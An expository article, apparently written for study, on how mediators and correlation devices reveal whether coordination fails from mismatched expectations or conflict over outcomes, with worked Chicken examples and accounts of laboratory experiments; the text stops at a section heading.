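# Mediators and correlation devices as a test of why coordination fails

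## Background: coordination, conflict and correlated equilibrium

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Two drivers who reach a crossing from different roads at the same moment face such a choice. Each can go or wait. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, neither gets across. If one goes while the other waits, both get home, one a few seconds later. Neither driver can pick a good action without some idea of what the other will do.

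A traffic light solves the problem by showing green to one driver and red to the other. A driver who expects the other to obey does best by obeying too, since running the red means meeting a car and stopping at the green wastes time. Sensible drivers would therefore follow the light even without fines or police. Game theorists call the light a correlation device, meaning a random mechanism with known probabilities that sends each player a signal before play. A mediator is a third party that operates such a device and recommends an action to each player. Players can ignore an ordinary mediator's recommendation, but a delegation mediator chooses the action of every player who authorises it to.

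Economists have used mediators in laboratory games mostly to test whether people behave as the theory predicts. Their experiments also bear on why two parties so often miss an outcome that both would accept. When two drivers crash at a crossing, there are at least two possible explanations. Each may have thought the other would wait, or each may have known that the other wanted to go first and still refused to give way. If a traffic light stopped the crashes, that would not necessarily show that the first explanation was right.

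### Equilibria and two kinds of failure

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The crossing has two pure equilibria, meaning ones without randomising. In each, one driver goes and the other waits. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Each goes with the probability that makes going and waiting equally good for the other, so neither has a reason to change. In this equilibrium the drivers sometimes crash, although neither is making a mistake given how the other behaves.

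A coordination game has several equilibria, and players do badly if they aim at different ones. The textbook case is the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a version in which they get 2 and 1 at one place, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different places. Aumann also asks why anyone should expect an equilibrium at all. Player 1 will play their part in it only if player 2 does, and player 2 only if player 1 does, an argument he describes as "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". Expecting a particular equilibrium is even harder to justify when there are two, because the definition of equilibrium doesn't indicate which one to expect.

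A bad outcome can arise from a selection failure, in which players expect different equilibria although each would accept a shared one. It can also arise from a conflict over outcomes, in which a player rejects or holds out against an available equilibrium in favour of another result. An observer sees the same bad outcome in both cases, but the remedies differ. A convention or a timely announcement should fix a selection failure but not a conflict over outcomes, because a player who is holding out already understands the convention and dislikes it.

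*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction, with a different boundary. It classifies failures among AI agents that ought to cooperate by what the agents want. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objectives, meaning that they rank all outcomes identically. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win do not have the same objectives in this sense. Conflict is failure in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' objectives overlap only in part. It covers every outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make one agent better off and none worse off.

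Their illustration of miscoordination also comes from the road. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which they describe as requiring a move to the left. A vision model then described road scenes to both. The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while the unspecialised base models failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters trained the models to be incompatible, so the figure doesn't estimate how often deployed agents would clash, and the models are several generations old. The example is still a very clear case of selection failure, because nothing in the task made left better than right.

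The two classifications can differ when agents have mixed motives. For example, two agents dividing a resource may together demand more than there is. Each may have wrongly expected the other to settle for less, or one may have refused a division it knew was on offer. Hammond and colleagues count both cases as conflict and list multiple equilibria as one possible cause. Under the definitions above, the wrong expectation is a selection failure, and only the refusal is a conflict over outcomes. Classifying failures by the agents' objectives is useful to designers who can set those objectives, but it doesn't explain why a particular pair failed.

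Whether objectives are shared or mixed is also a matter of degree. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as close enough to common interest, since a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. Agents with the same preferences can coordinate easily if they can talk, because one can announce what it will do, the rest can adapt, and none gains by lying. For agents without enough shared history to learn from, Hammond and colleagues name communication and correlation devices as ways to exchange the missing information. They also mention that AI systems could act as mediators in disputes.

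### Correlated equilibrium

In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the players randomise independently. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped the independence. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review also titled *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell one of his examples. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 only whether it picked C. Player 1 takes one action if told the device picked A and another otherwise; player 2 does the same with C. In the example's three-by-three game, each of these strategies is a best reply to the other, and both players expect a payoff of 5. The game's best Nash equilibrium gives each player 4⅔. The players achieve the higher payoff without making binding commitments, by letting their actions depend on correlated signals.

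In his 1987 paper, Aumann recast the idea in terms of suggestions. Chance draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and each player receives their own part as a suggestion. The distribution over combinations is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from their suggestion while the others follow theirs. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, describes the same arrangement with a mediator in place of chance, who picks the combination at random and tells each player only their own part. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, quote Myerson's later description of the mediator as "a person or machine that can help the players communicate and share ...".

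Players can reach the same outcomes under each of these formulations. If they can sustain a distribution of outcomes with some other kind of signal, they can also sustain it with direct recommendations of actions. This result, called the revelation principle, lets an experimenter test the theory with plain advice such as "play C".

The condition that nobody gains by deviating is the obedience constraint. For any one player it is

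**Σₛ p(r, s) · u(r, s) ≥ Σₛ p(r, s) · u(d, s)**

Here r is the action the mediator recommends to this player, d is an action the player could take instead, and s stands for the recommendations to everyone else. The sum Σₛ is over all possible s, and p(r, s) is the probability that the mediator draws r and s together. If the others do as recommended, the player's payoff is u(r, s) from taking r and u(d, s) from taking d. The inequality must hold for every player, every r that the mediator might recommend and every alternative d.

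The left side measures the player's expected payoff from obeying, and the right side measures the expected payoff from deviating. Strictly, a player who hears r should weight each s by its probability given r, which is p(r, s) divided by the overall probability of hearing r. That divisor is the same on both sides, so it cancels.

The constraint permits ties between obeying and disobeying a recommendation. In Myerson's own example, the mixed equilibrium pays each player 2.5, a coin toss between the two pure equilibria pays 3, and private recommendations from a mediator pay 3⅓. Yet each player has one recommendation at which obeying and disobeying both pay 2.5. This still counts as an equilibrium because disobeying brings no gain, but someone who wanted real people to obey would look for a larger margin in favour of obeying. Finding a good distribution is at least easy, because the constraints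 are linear in the probabilities. The lecture notes *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium* (Narahari, 2012) set up the same game as a linear program that maximises the players' total payoff.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, with independent recommendations. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that, for all but exceptional payoffs, correlation can improve on any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise.

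In some games, no correlation device can improve the outcome. Aumann gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the 6 would give each player 3 on average, but the player assigned the 0 would defect and take 1 instead. This failure is neither of the two kinds above, since there is no better equilibrium that the players could have missed or refused. A mediator who only advises can therefore help diagnose a failure only in games that have an equilibrium worth recommending.

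Aumann also showed that if all players start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and each maximises expected payoff given what they know, their actions form a correlated equilibrium, with or without an identifiable mediator. Duffy and Feltovich report Faruk Gul's objection that the common prior is not so easily justified. Experimenters can avoid this objection, as Duffy and Feltovich do, by announcing the mediator's probabilities to everyone before play.

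### A game of Chicken, worked in full

Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Duffy and Feltovich use the version below. Each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
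| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Unlike at the crossing, caution on both sides is a good outcome here. When both players cooperate, they get 14 points in total, against 12 when only one defects. But this is not an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 9 by defecting and only 7 by cooperating. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates. In each, the player who gets 9 is the favoured player and the player who gets 3 is the unfavoured one.

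To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose that the other player defects with probability q. Defecting earns 9 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 9(1 − q). The expected payoff from cooperating is 3q + 7(1 − q), or 7 − 4q. The two are equal when q = 2/5, and each is then 5.4. If each player defects with probability 2/5, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both defect 16 per cent of the time. A player who thinks the other will defect with a probability above 2/5 does better by cooperating, and one who thinks the probability is lower does better by defecting.

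Suppose both players see the result of a fair coin toss. Heads recommends that player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate, and tails recommends the reverse. If they obey, each gets 9 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 6. The coin is a public device, meaning that each player can infer the other's recommendation from it, so it is easy to check that both want to obey. The player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate and prefers 9 to 7, while the player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect and prefers 3 to 0.

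A mediator can do better with private recommendations, which can leave a player unsure what the other was told. Suppose the mediator draws one of three outcomes with probability 1/3 each: player 1 defects alone, player 2 defects alone, or both cooperate. The mediator then tells each player only their own action. If both obey, each gets 9, 3 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 6⅓.

The game is symmetric, so checking the constraints for player 1 is enough.

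- *The recommendation is D.* Only one of the three outcomes has player 1 defecting, and in it player 2 cooperates. Obeying pays 9 and disobeying pays 7. In the terms of the formula, 1/3 · 9 = 3 is at least 1/3 · 7 = 2⅓.
- *The recommendation is C.* Two of the three outcomes fit, and they are equally likely, so player 2 defects with probability 1/2. Obeying pays (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and disobeying pays (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. In the terms of the formula, 1/3 · 3 + 1/3 · 7 = 3⅓ is at least 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 9 = 3.

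Both constraints hold, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. The gain depends on secrecy. If the players could see both recommendations, each would defect whenever the mediator recommended C to both, knowing that the other was about to cooperate. A player who sees only a C recommendation obeys because there is an even chance that the other is about to defect, and the margin for obeying is only half a point. Suppose that player 2 obeys every C recommendation but disobeys some of the D recommendations. Once the share of disobeyed D recommendations passes one in five, the probability of meeting a defection drops below 2/5, and player 1 does better to defect after hearing C. Doubt about the other player is therefore enough to make a player disobey, even without a conflict over payoffs.

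The mediator could recommend mutual cooperation a little more often than one time in three. If each outcome in which only one player cooperates has probability x, mutual cooperation has probability 1 − 2x. The constraint on a C recommendation is then 3x ≥ 2(1 − 2x), so x must be at least 2/7 and mutual cooperation can have probability at most 3/7. At that limit each player gets 6 3/7, the highest equal payoff in any correlated equilibrium of this game. The constraints also allow distributions that pay each player as little as 4.5, less than the mixed equilibrium without a mediator. Duffy and Feltovich therefore gave their subjects four kinds of recommendations, including a harmful equilibrium and an attractive distribution that violates the constraints.

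### What following a recommendation seems to show

Suppose that two players keep ending in mutual defection, and a mediator begins to recommend one of the equilibria. If they follow the recommendations and the failures stop, the simple inference is that they had lacked a shared expectation, so the trouble was a selection failure. If they ignore the recommendations, the inference is that at least one of them did not want the recommended outcome, so the trouble was a conflict over outcomes. This is reasonable because a recommendation can change only what the players expect of each other, not their payoffs, so it should help with a problem of expectations but not with one of preferences.

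The follow rate is the share of recommendations that players obey. It can be well above zero even when players ignore the recommendations, because they will often choose the recommended action by chance. In the Chicken game above, players who stick to the mixed equilibrium cooperate 60 per cent of the time whatever the mediator recommends. With the three-outcome mediator, they would appear to follow 60 per cent of the C recommendations and 40 per cent of the D recommendations, or 53 per cent overall. It is therefore useful to compare the follow rate with how often players choose the same action when nobody recommends it.

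A follow rate that is low even by that standard may be a new selection failure, in which both players would gladly follow the mediator but each expects the other not to. This can happen because ignoring the mediator is always an equilibrium too. If player 2 ignores the mediator, player 1's recommendation carries no information about what player 2 will do, so player 1 may as well ignore it. Duffy and Feltovich note that their game has three of these "babbling" equilibria, one for each of its Nash equilibria, as well as other equilibria. With the fair coin, there is even one in which both players always do the opposite of what the mediator recommends. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, observe that a correlation device makes the coordination problem worse by adding equilibria. The players now have to agree on whether to use the device, and perhaps on what its signals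 mean, before it can help them coordinate.

Forges and Ray also point out simpler explanations. Subjects may not understand the conditional probabilities, may not reason in terms of expected payoffs, or may not believe that their partner is rational. None of these is a conflict over outcomes. How much weight babbling deserves is partly an empirical question. Plain advice from an experimenter is conspicuous, so subjects can coordinate on it, and Forges and Ray find that the vast majority of subjects whom a mediator invites to follow recommendations do so, though they add that it is hard to tell why.

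That last remark matters because obedience is ambiguous too. People may follow a signal even when they disagree about the outcome, as drivers obey traffic lights although each would rather go first. Suppose two players each want the 9, say so, and defect in the hope that the other will give in first. They understand each other perfectly, but their conflict over the outcome leaves them with nothing. If they were offered the fair coin, they might well accept it, since it is worth 6 to each of them and neither has to give in. The follow rate would then be close to 100 per cent, and the simple inference would wrongly attribute their earlier failure to a selection problem.

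The lottery settles the dispute by giving both players the same chance of the better outcome. Removing the lottery and having the mediator name the same favoured player every time may not show whether coordination had failed because the players lacked a shared expectation or because they disagreed about who should get the 9. Players who had lacked only a shared expectation would lose little by following the recommendation. A player who had been holding out for the 9 would have reason to resent it, but might obey too. Once the recommendation makes the unfavoured player certain that the other will defect, that player gets 3 by obeying and 0 by disobeying, and can take the 3 while still disagreeing about who should have had the 9.

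## A shared coin toss in Battle of the Sexes

In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy and colleagues tested a fair coin toss under about the easiest conditions possible. Their game was a Battle of the Sexes with two actions, X and Y.

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses X** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 9 |

Player 1 prefers to meet at X and player 2 at Y. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4 and expects 9/4 points. They miss each other in 62.5 per cent of games. In nine out of ten of those misses, both players have gone to their own favourite, so an observer could easily mistake the mixed equilibrium for a contest of wills.

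A coin toss that sends both players to X or both to Y gives each an average payoff of 6. A player who expects the other to follow the coin does best to follow it too, since doing so yields 9 or 3 and deviating yields nothing. Even the player who loses the toss gets 3, more than the average of 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium.

### Six treatments

The subjects were 214 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They played 60 rounds each, always in the same role. At the start of each round, the computer announced X or Y in some sessions and @ or # in others, with both symbols equally likely. In the remaining sessions it announced nothing. Both players always saw the same announcement and knew that they did. The instructions avoided the word "recommendation" and left subjects free to use or ignore the announcements.

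Duffy and colleagues crossed these three conditions with two ways of matching people. Some subjects kept one partner for all 60 rounds. The others played in groups of six, with three people in each role, and each round they met a random partner from the opposite role. Each kind of signal had nine such groups and eight or nine fixed pairs. After every round, the players saw both choices and both payoffs.

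In each cell of the table below, the first number covers all 60 rounds and the second covers the last ten. The final column gives the share of games in which both players took the action their group had come to associate with the signal. Duffy and colleagues inferred that association from the last ten rounds and scored any group or pair without one as zero.

| Signal | Partner | Coordinated (%) | Average payoff | Coordinated by using the signal (%) |
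|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | changing | 91.1 / 99.3 | 5.47 / 5.96 | 90.7 / 99.3 |
| @ or # | changing | 58.0 / 67.4 | 3.48 / 4.04 | 31.6 / 40.0 |
| None | changing | 54.8 / 59.6 | 3.29 / 3.58 | – |
| X or Y | fixed | 85.7 / 87.8 | 5.14 / 5.27 | 70.9 / 76.7 |
| @ or # | fixed | 91.5 / 100 | 5.49 / 6.00 | 67.1 / 75.0 |
| None | fixed | 86.9 / 80.0 | 5.21 / 4.80 | – |

Among people with changing partners, announcing X or Y almost eliminated coordination failures. Without a signal, both players chose their own favourite in 39 per cent of games, and both chose the other's favourite in only 6 per cent. The groups without a signal still did better than the mixed equilibrium, partly because some moved towards one outcome. In one group, players coordinated on X in 84 per cent of games and never on Y, so those in player 2's role kept accepting the lower payoff of 3.

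A fair coin can resolve a conflict over outcomes as well as confusion, so the 99 per cent figure alone does not show which problem it solved. The few disobedient choices give a little more information. When the announcement favoured one player, the unfavoured player disobeyed it 7 to 9 per cent of the time and the favoured player about 2 per cent, a ratio of a little over four to one. This difference is only weak evidence that players resented the worse outcome, because a player who ignored the announcements and kept to the mixed equilibrium would disobey three-quarters of the unfavourable ones and a quarter of the favourable ones, which is already a ratio of three to one. Disobedience had also almost disappeared by the last ten rounds.

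### Symbols without a meaning

The @ and # announcements offered the same lottery over the same payoffs. Yet people with changing partners coordinated about as often with these symbols as with no signal, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Four of the nine groups had formed no consistent link between symbols and actions by the end. Of the other five, three took @ to mean X and two took it to mean Y. Only one group followed its convention in every game of the last ten rounds.

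One of the four groups without a convention played almost exactly as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Members in player 1's role chose X 77 per cent of the time, and those in player 2's role chose it 26 per cent of the time. They earned 2.20 points a round, but could have earned 6 by following the device that was on their screens throughout.

An experimenter who saw only that group might wrongly conclude that its members had rejected the coin. Students from the same university almost always accepted the same coin when its sides were called X and Y. The payoffs, probabilities and number of rounds were identical, so neither a conflict over outcomes nor a general unwillingness to follow a signal can explain the difference. Before the players could use the symbols, they had to solve a second coordination problem, agreeing on what the symbols meant.

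The revelation principle, under which direct recommendations can achieve whatever other signals can, assumes that players agree on what each signal means. Duffy and colleagues also made this agreement fairly easy to reach. They used only two symbols for two actions, and their instructions listed @ before #, which may have hinted that @ went with X. A signal with more possible values, or no natural order, might be harder to learn.

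### Partners who could do without the signal

Fixed partners had much less trouble with the symbols. Six of the eight pairs settled on a meaning for them, and all eight coordinated in each of the last ten rounds. The other two pairs alternated between X and Y from round to round, and coordinated 98 and 95 per cent of the time over the whole session.

Taking turns gives each player an average payoff of 6, the same as the coin. It also guarantees an even split after any even number of rounds, whereas a run of tosses may favour one player. But each player has to know what happened last time, so it doesn't work with a new partner every round. A pair that takes turns will match a random announcement about half the time by chance, so it would have a low follow rate despite coordinating nearly perfectly.

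Duffy and colleagues conclude that playing with a fixed partner can substitute for a correlation device, and that fixed partners often ignored the device when they had one. The first conclusion has good support. Seven of the nine fixed pairs without a signal took turns, two of them without a miss, and coordination over the full 60 rounds did not differ significantly between the three fixed-partner treatments. The second conclusion needs some qualification, because 13 of the 17 fixed pairs with a signal used it and only two took turns instead.

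The remaining two pairs saw the plain X or Y announcement, and their choices look much more like conflict. In one pair, player 1 chose X in all 60 rounds, whatever the computer announced. Player 2 resisted at times but accepted the payoff of 3 in each of the last ten rounds. In the other pair, player 2 chose Y in all 60 rounds. Player 1 also chose Y in about half of them but then stopped, so both players earned nothing in the last ten. Player 1's choices had matched the announcement in 44 of the 60 rounds, which suggests that player 1, unlike player 2, was willing to use the coin.

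Both pairs had a clear, fair signal and plenty of time to learn it, so confusion probably doesn't explain either result. But only one pair ended up failing to coordinate. The other averaged a payoff of 6 over the last ten rounds, the same as if it had obeyed the coin, but the same player got the 9 every time. Coordination rates and average payoffs can be the same whether the players agree to share or one gives in, so an experimenter also needs to look at each player's payoff.

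### Irrelevant announcements in a market

Economists call a public event a sunspot if it does not affect people's preferences, resources or technology but can still affect an economy because people expect others to react to it. The @ and # announcements are sunspots. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) looked for the same effect in a market and reported the first direct evidence of equilibria that depend on such events.

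Their result depended on how people traded. The sunspot equilibria always appeared in a closed-book call market, which gathers orders and executes them together without showing them to other traders, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders could see each other's bids and offers. Traders may have relied on the announcement when they had little other information and needed it less when they could watch each other, much as fixed partners could rely on their shared history. Duffy and Fisher also found that the traders needed a common understanding of what the announcement meant.

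People don't always follow announcements of this kind, even when they can. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna found in *Are Sunspots Learnable?* that subjects in a laboratory economy could coordinate on irrelevant announcements, but in some cases play appeared to converge to a steady high or low outcome instead. Like the pairs that took turns, subjects could ignore the announcements and still coordinate.

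### Whether the source of a signal matters

The announcement of X or Y came from a computer, so it carried no authority and wasn't advice. People might follow a signal more readily if it came from a person, especially one who seemed to have earned the right to give advice. McAdams and Nadler (2003) examined this in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* to learn whether law can influence people simply by drawing attention to one outcome, apart from any punishment or respect for authority.

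They used Hawk-Dove, another name for Chicken. A player who chooses Hawk against Dove gets $2 and the other gets nothing. Two Doves get $1 each, and two Hawks lose $1 each. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Hawk half the time and expects 50 cents. A random signal that always assigns one player Hawk and the other Dove raises the average to $1. But the player assigned Dove then expects nothing, less than the 50 cents from the mixed equilibrium. Hawk-Dove is therefore a harder test of obedience than the Battle of the Sexes above, where the loser of the toss still does better than in the mixed equilibrium.

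McAdams and Nadler recruited 103 undergraduates, of whom 95 played about nine rounds, each against a different opponent. They ran two sessions of each of four conditions. One condition had no signal. In another, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone, and it pointed to one of the two pure equilibria. In the other two, a fellow student acted as leader and wrote a message on the blackboard. The experimenters chose the leaders at random in one of these conditions and by a quiz about a recent primary election in the other. They secretly told the leaders what to write, so that the messages followed the same order as the spinner's results, and paid them according to how many pairs complied.

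| Source of the signal | Choices that matched it (%) |
|---|---|
| None (what the signal would have been) | 51 |
| Spinner | 65 |
| Leader chosen at random | 74 |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76 |

All three signals had a statistically significant effect compared with no signal. The evidence that the signal's source mattered is weaker. The quiz-chosen leaders had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the randomly chosen leaders did not, and the two kinds of leader did not differ detectably. Each condition had only two sessions, so some of the gap between a leader and the spinner could also come from differences between the groups of students. The spinner's effect makes it fairly clear that a signal didn't need authority to change behaviour.

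Subjects were about 14 percentage points less likely to follow the signal when it indicated Hawk than when it indicated Dove. Caution is a likelier explanation than resentment at being the unfavoured player, because a player who chooses Hawk loses a dollar if the opponent does the same. If resentment had been the main obstacle, subjects should have followed Dove signals less often than Hawk signals. Subjects may have preferred Dove largely regardless of the signal, since McAdams and Nadler found no significant difference in how much a signal increased the choice of each action.

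After the last round, the subjects rated the fairness of their opponents' choices on a seven-point scale. They gave an average of 5.3 to choices that matched the signal and 4.5 to those that didn't. They were especially critical of opponents who played Hawk when the signal had indicated Dove. This suggests that a signal may change more than what players expect of each other. If a spinner can make one player's claim to the $2 seem fair, the other player may be more willing to give way. But the subjects gave their ratings after playing, so it isn't clear whether a sense of fairness caused the compliance or came from it.

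### Correlated play without a device

The pairs that took turns had correlated their actions without any outside signal. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, asked how far players can get in this way if they simply learn from experience. They drew on a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell about regret. Suppose a player has been choosing action j. The regret for not having chosen k is

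**r(j, k) = m(j, k) − M(j)**

Here M(j) is the player's average payoff in the rounds when they chose j, and m(j, k) is what they would have averaged in those rounds by choosing k, if the other player's choices had stayed the same. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players switch actions with probabilities proportional to a version of this regret, and don't switch when it is negative, their long-run frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The players don't need a mediator or knowledge of each other's payoffs. The theorem doesn't predict which correlated equilibrium they will reach, and the set includes every Nash equilibrium.

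Friedman and colleagues ran 24 online sessions with 274 subjects. Each subject played eight games of 50 periods, with the same partner throughout a game. Some subjects saw m(j, k) for each alternative ("counterfactual" feedback), while others saw only the average that each action had earned them so far ("average" feedback). In the low-information sessions, subjects learned nothing about their partner's choices or payoffs. In the high-information sessions, they also saw their own payoff table and their partner's choices and payoffs.

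One of the games was Chicken. Each player earned 100 if both defected and 500 if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 600 and the other player earned 200. The experimenters hoped to see the three-outcome equilibrium from the earlier Chicken example, which gives each player an average of about 433 here. The table gives the percentages for the last 30 periods of each game.

| Information | Feedback | Both cooperated | One defected | Both defected |
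|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Counterfactual | 7 | 85 | 7 |
| Low | Average | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| High | Counterfactual | 58 | 26 | 17 |
| High | Average | 44 | 34 | 23 |
| *Hoped-for equilibrium* | | 33 | 67 | 0 |

With low information and counterfactual feedback, the two outcomes with a lone defector occurred about equally often, at 40 and 45 per cent. Most pairs had settled on one of the two and stayed there, so the same player kept getting 600 while the other got 200. A shared fair coin would also produce a nearly even split overall, but each pair would switch between the two outcomes. The unfavoured players couldn't see that they were getting less than their partners, because their screens showed only their own payoffs. When the subjects could see both payoffs, mutual cooperation became the most common outcome, although it is not an equilibrium of a single round. Friedman and colleagues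 suggest that the extra information helped pairs find a fairer and more profitable arrangement.

The other game gives better evidence of correlated play. Each player has three actions. Three of the nine combinations pay both players nothing, and the other six pay one player 200 and the other 100. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random among the three actions, which produces a zero-payoff combination a third of the time and pays each player 100 on average. A correlated equilibrium that avoids those combinations pays each player 150 on average. In the low-information sessions, subjects played zero-payoff combinations in about 15 per cent of periods with counterfactual feedback and 21 per cent with average feedback. With counterfactual feedback, 43 per cent of pairs had average payoffs within the range that correlated equilibria can produce. That range covers only 11 per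 cent of the feasible payoffs by Friedman and colleagues' measure.

These subjects did have a shared history to react to, of up to 50 periods with the same partner. People who meet a new partner each time have much less shared history, and in the Battle of the Sexes experiment those without a signal still failed to coordinate in 40 per cent of games after 50 rounds of practice.

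## Recommendations in Chicken that pay, do not pay or cannot hold

The students in the Battle of the Sexes may have followed the coin toss because they saw that it paid, or just because the screen seemed to suggest it. An experimenter can separate these explanations by also giving people bad advice. Duffy and Feltovich did this in Chicken, with four sets of recommendations that differ in how much they pay and in whether they form an equilibrium.

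They used the payoffs from the worked example: 9 for a lone defector and 3 for the other player, 7 each when both cooperate, and nothing when both defect. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds with changing partners. Each player received a private recommendation in 20 of the rounds and none in the other 20. The rounds with recommendations came first in half the sessions and last in the rest.

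Each session used one of the four sets, so 48 subjects played with each set. The experimenters read the set's probabilities aloud before play. They told subjects that the recommendations were optional and used a quiz question to check that everyone understood this, but they never mentioned that following them might pay. After each round, both players saw both recommendations, both actions and both payoffs.

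| Treatment | Both told to defect | Only one told to defect | Both told to cooperate | Average payoff if both obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Bad | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Very good | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 6.8 |

The "good" treatment is the three-outcome mediator from the worked example, and the "Nash" treatment is the fair coin, which always picks a pure Nash equilibrium. The "bad" treatment is also a correlated equilibrium, but it gives players less than the 5.4 they can expect from the mixed equilibrium without a mediator.

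The recommendations in the "very good" treatment pay the most if both players follow them, but following them is not an equilibrium. A player who hears C knows that the other player also heard C with probability 8/9. If the other player obeys, cooperating pays 7 · 8/9 + 3 · 1/9, or about 6.56, while defecting pays 9 · 8/9, which is 8. The gain from defecting after hearing C grows as the player becomes more confident that the other will obey.

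### How often people obeyed

In the rounds without recommendations, both players defected in 15.9 per cent of games, only one defected in 49.7 per cent and both cooperated in 34.3 per cent. The mixed equilibrium predicts 16, 48 and 36 per cent, which is close enough that the last column below uses it to estimate how often people would choose the recommended action by chance. All figures are percentages.

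| Treatment | D recommendations followed | C recommendations followed | All followed | All, if players kept to the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 73.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 53.1 |
| Nash | 56.7 | 77.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 |
| Bad | 47.7 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 48.3 |
| Very good | 51.1 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 58.0 |

The recommendations clearly affected behaviour in the good and Nash treatments. In both, all four sessions had follow rates above the benchmark, the strongest result a sign test on four sessions can give (p = 0.0625). In the bad and very good treatments, the overall follow rates were not significantly above the benchmark.

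The benchmark is only approximate, because play in nine of the 16 sessions drifted or stayed away from the mixed equilibrium. But the same data can be compared without a benchmark, because someone who ignores the mediator will cooperate equally often after hearing C or D. In the good treatment, subjects cooperated 73 per cent of the time after C and 27 per cent after D, a gap of 47 points before rounding. The gap was 34 points in the Nash treatment, 11 in the bad and 12 in the very good. On this measure too, subjects responded most to the recommendations that were both stable and profitable.

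Following the recommendations had much less effect on their earnings. Subjects averaged 5.39 points a round without recommendations, 5.65 with Nash recommendations, 5.44 with good ones, 5.35 with very good ones and 5.18 with bad ones. None of the differences between the four treatments was statistically significant. The good recommendations would have earned players 6.33 points a round if both had always followed them, but both did so in only 53 per cent of games. People can therefore follow a mediator's recommendations fairly often and still coordinate about as badly as before.

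### Obedience to please the experimenter

Duffy and Feltovich acknowledge that the word "recommendation" might have encouraged subjects to do what they thought the experimenter wanted. If that had been the main reason for obedience, subjects should have followed the very good recommendations about as readily as the good ones, since the same experimenters gave both in the same words. The very good treatment also offered the highest payoff, so subjects who just wanted a profitable plan should have followed it too. But the follow rate in that treatment was only about two points above the benchmark, and outcomes did not differ significantly from those without recommendations.

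In the very good treatment, subjects followed about 75 per cent of the C recommendations in the first five rounds, but only a little over half in the last five. Cooperation also fell over time in the rounds without recommendations, so this drop is not clear evidence that subjects first complied out of politeness and then stopped. In a regression, Duffy and Feltovich found that hearing C in this treatment had no detectable effect on cooperation, either at the start or later.

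The D recommendations in the very good treatment had some influence at first. A player who hears D can infer that the other player heard C, and should defect if the other is likely to obey. Subjects followed 51 per cent of these recommendations overall but only 23 per cent in the last five rounds, a rough figure based on about two dozen recommendations. The decline makes sense because nearly half of the players who heard C were defecting by then, which made cooperating the better reply.

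The very good treatment is strong evidence against unconditional obedience, but weaker evidence against a mild tendency to go along with the experimenter when there is little to lose. In the good treatment, for example, a subject who disobeys a C recommendation loses half a point if the partner obeys, so a subject who hadn't worked out the odds might have obeyed just to be agreeable.

The test also relies on announcing the full probabilities. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) shows what can happen when they are only partly disclosed, using a Chicken game between two firms that can stay small or expand. An analyst always tells both firms to stay small but discloses only that it never tells both to expand. If the firms treat the three remaining combinations as equally likely, each believes it is facing the good mediator and obeys. Each then earns 5, more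 than the 4⅔ it would get in the best correlated equilibrium.

People in this example obey the analyst's recommendations only because they don't know how the analyst chose them. An experimenter who disclosed equally little might conclude that subjects obey blindly when they are reasoning correctly from incomplete information. People would probably soon stop obeying in a setting like that of Duffy and Feltovich, where players could see after each round what the mediator had told the other.

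### Whether obeying still paid

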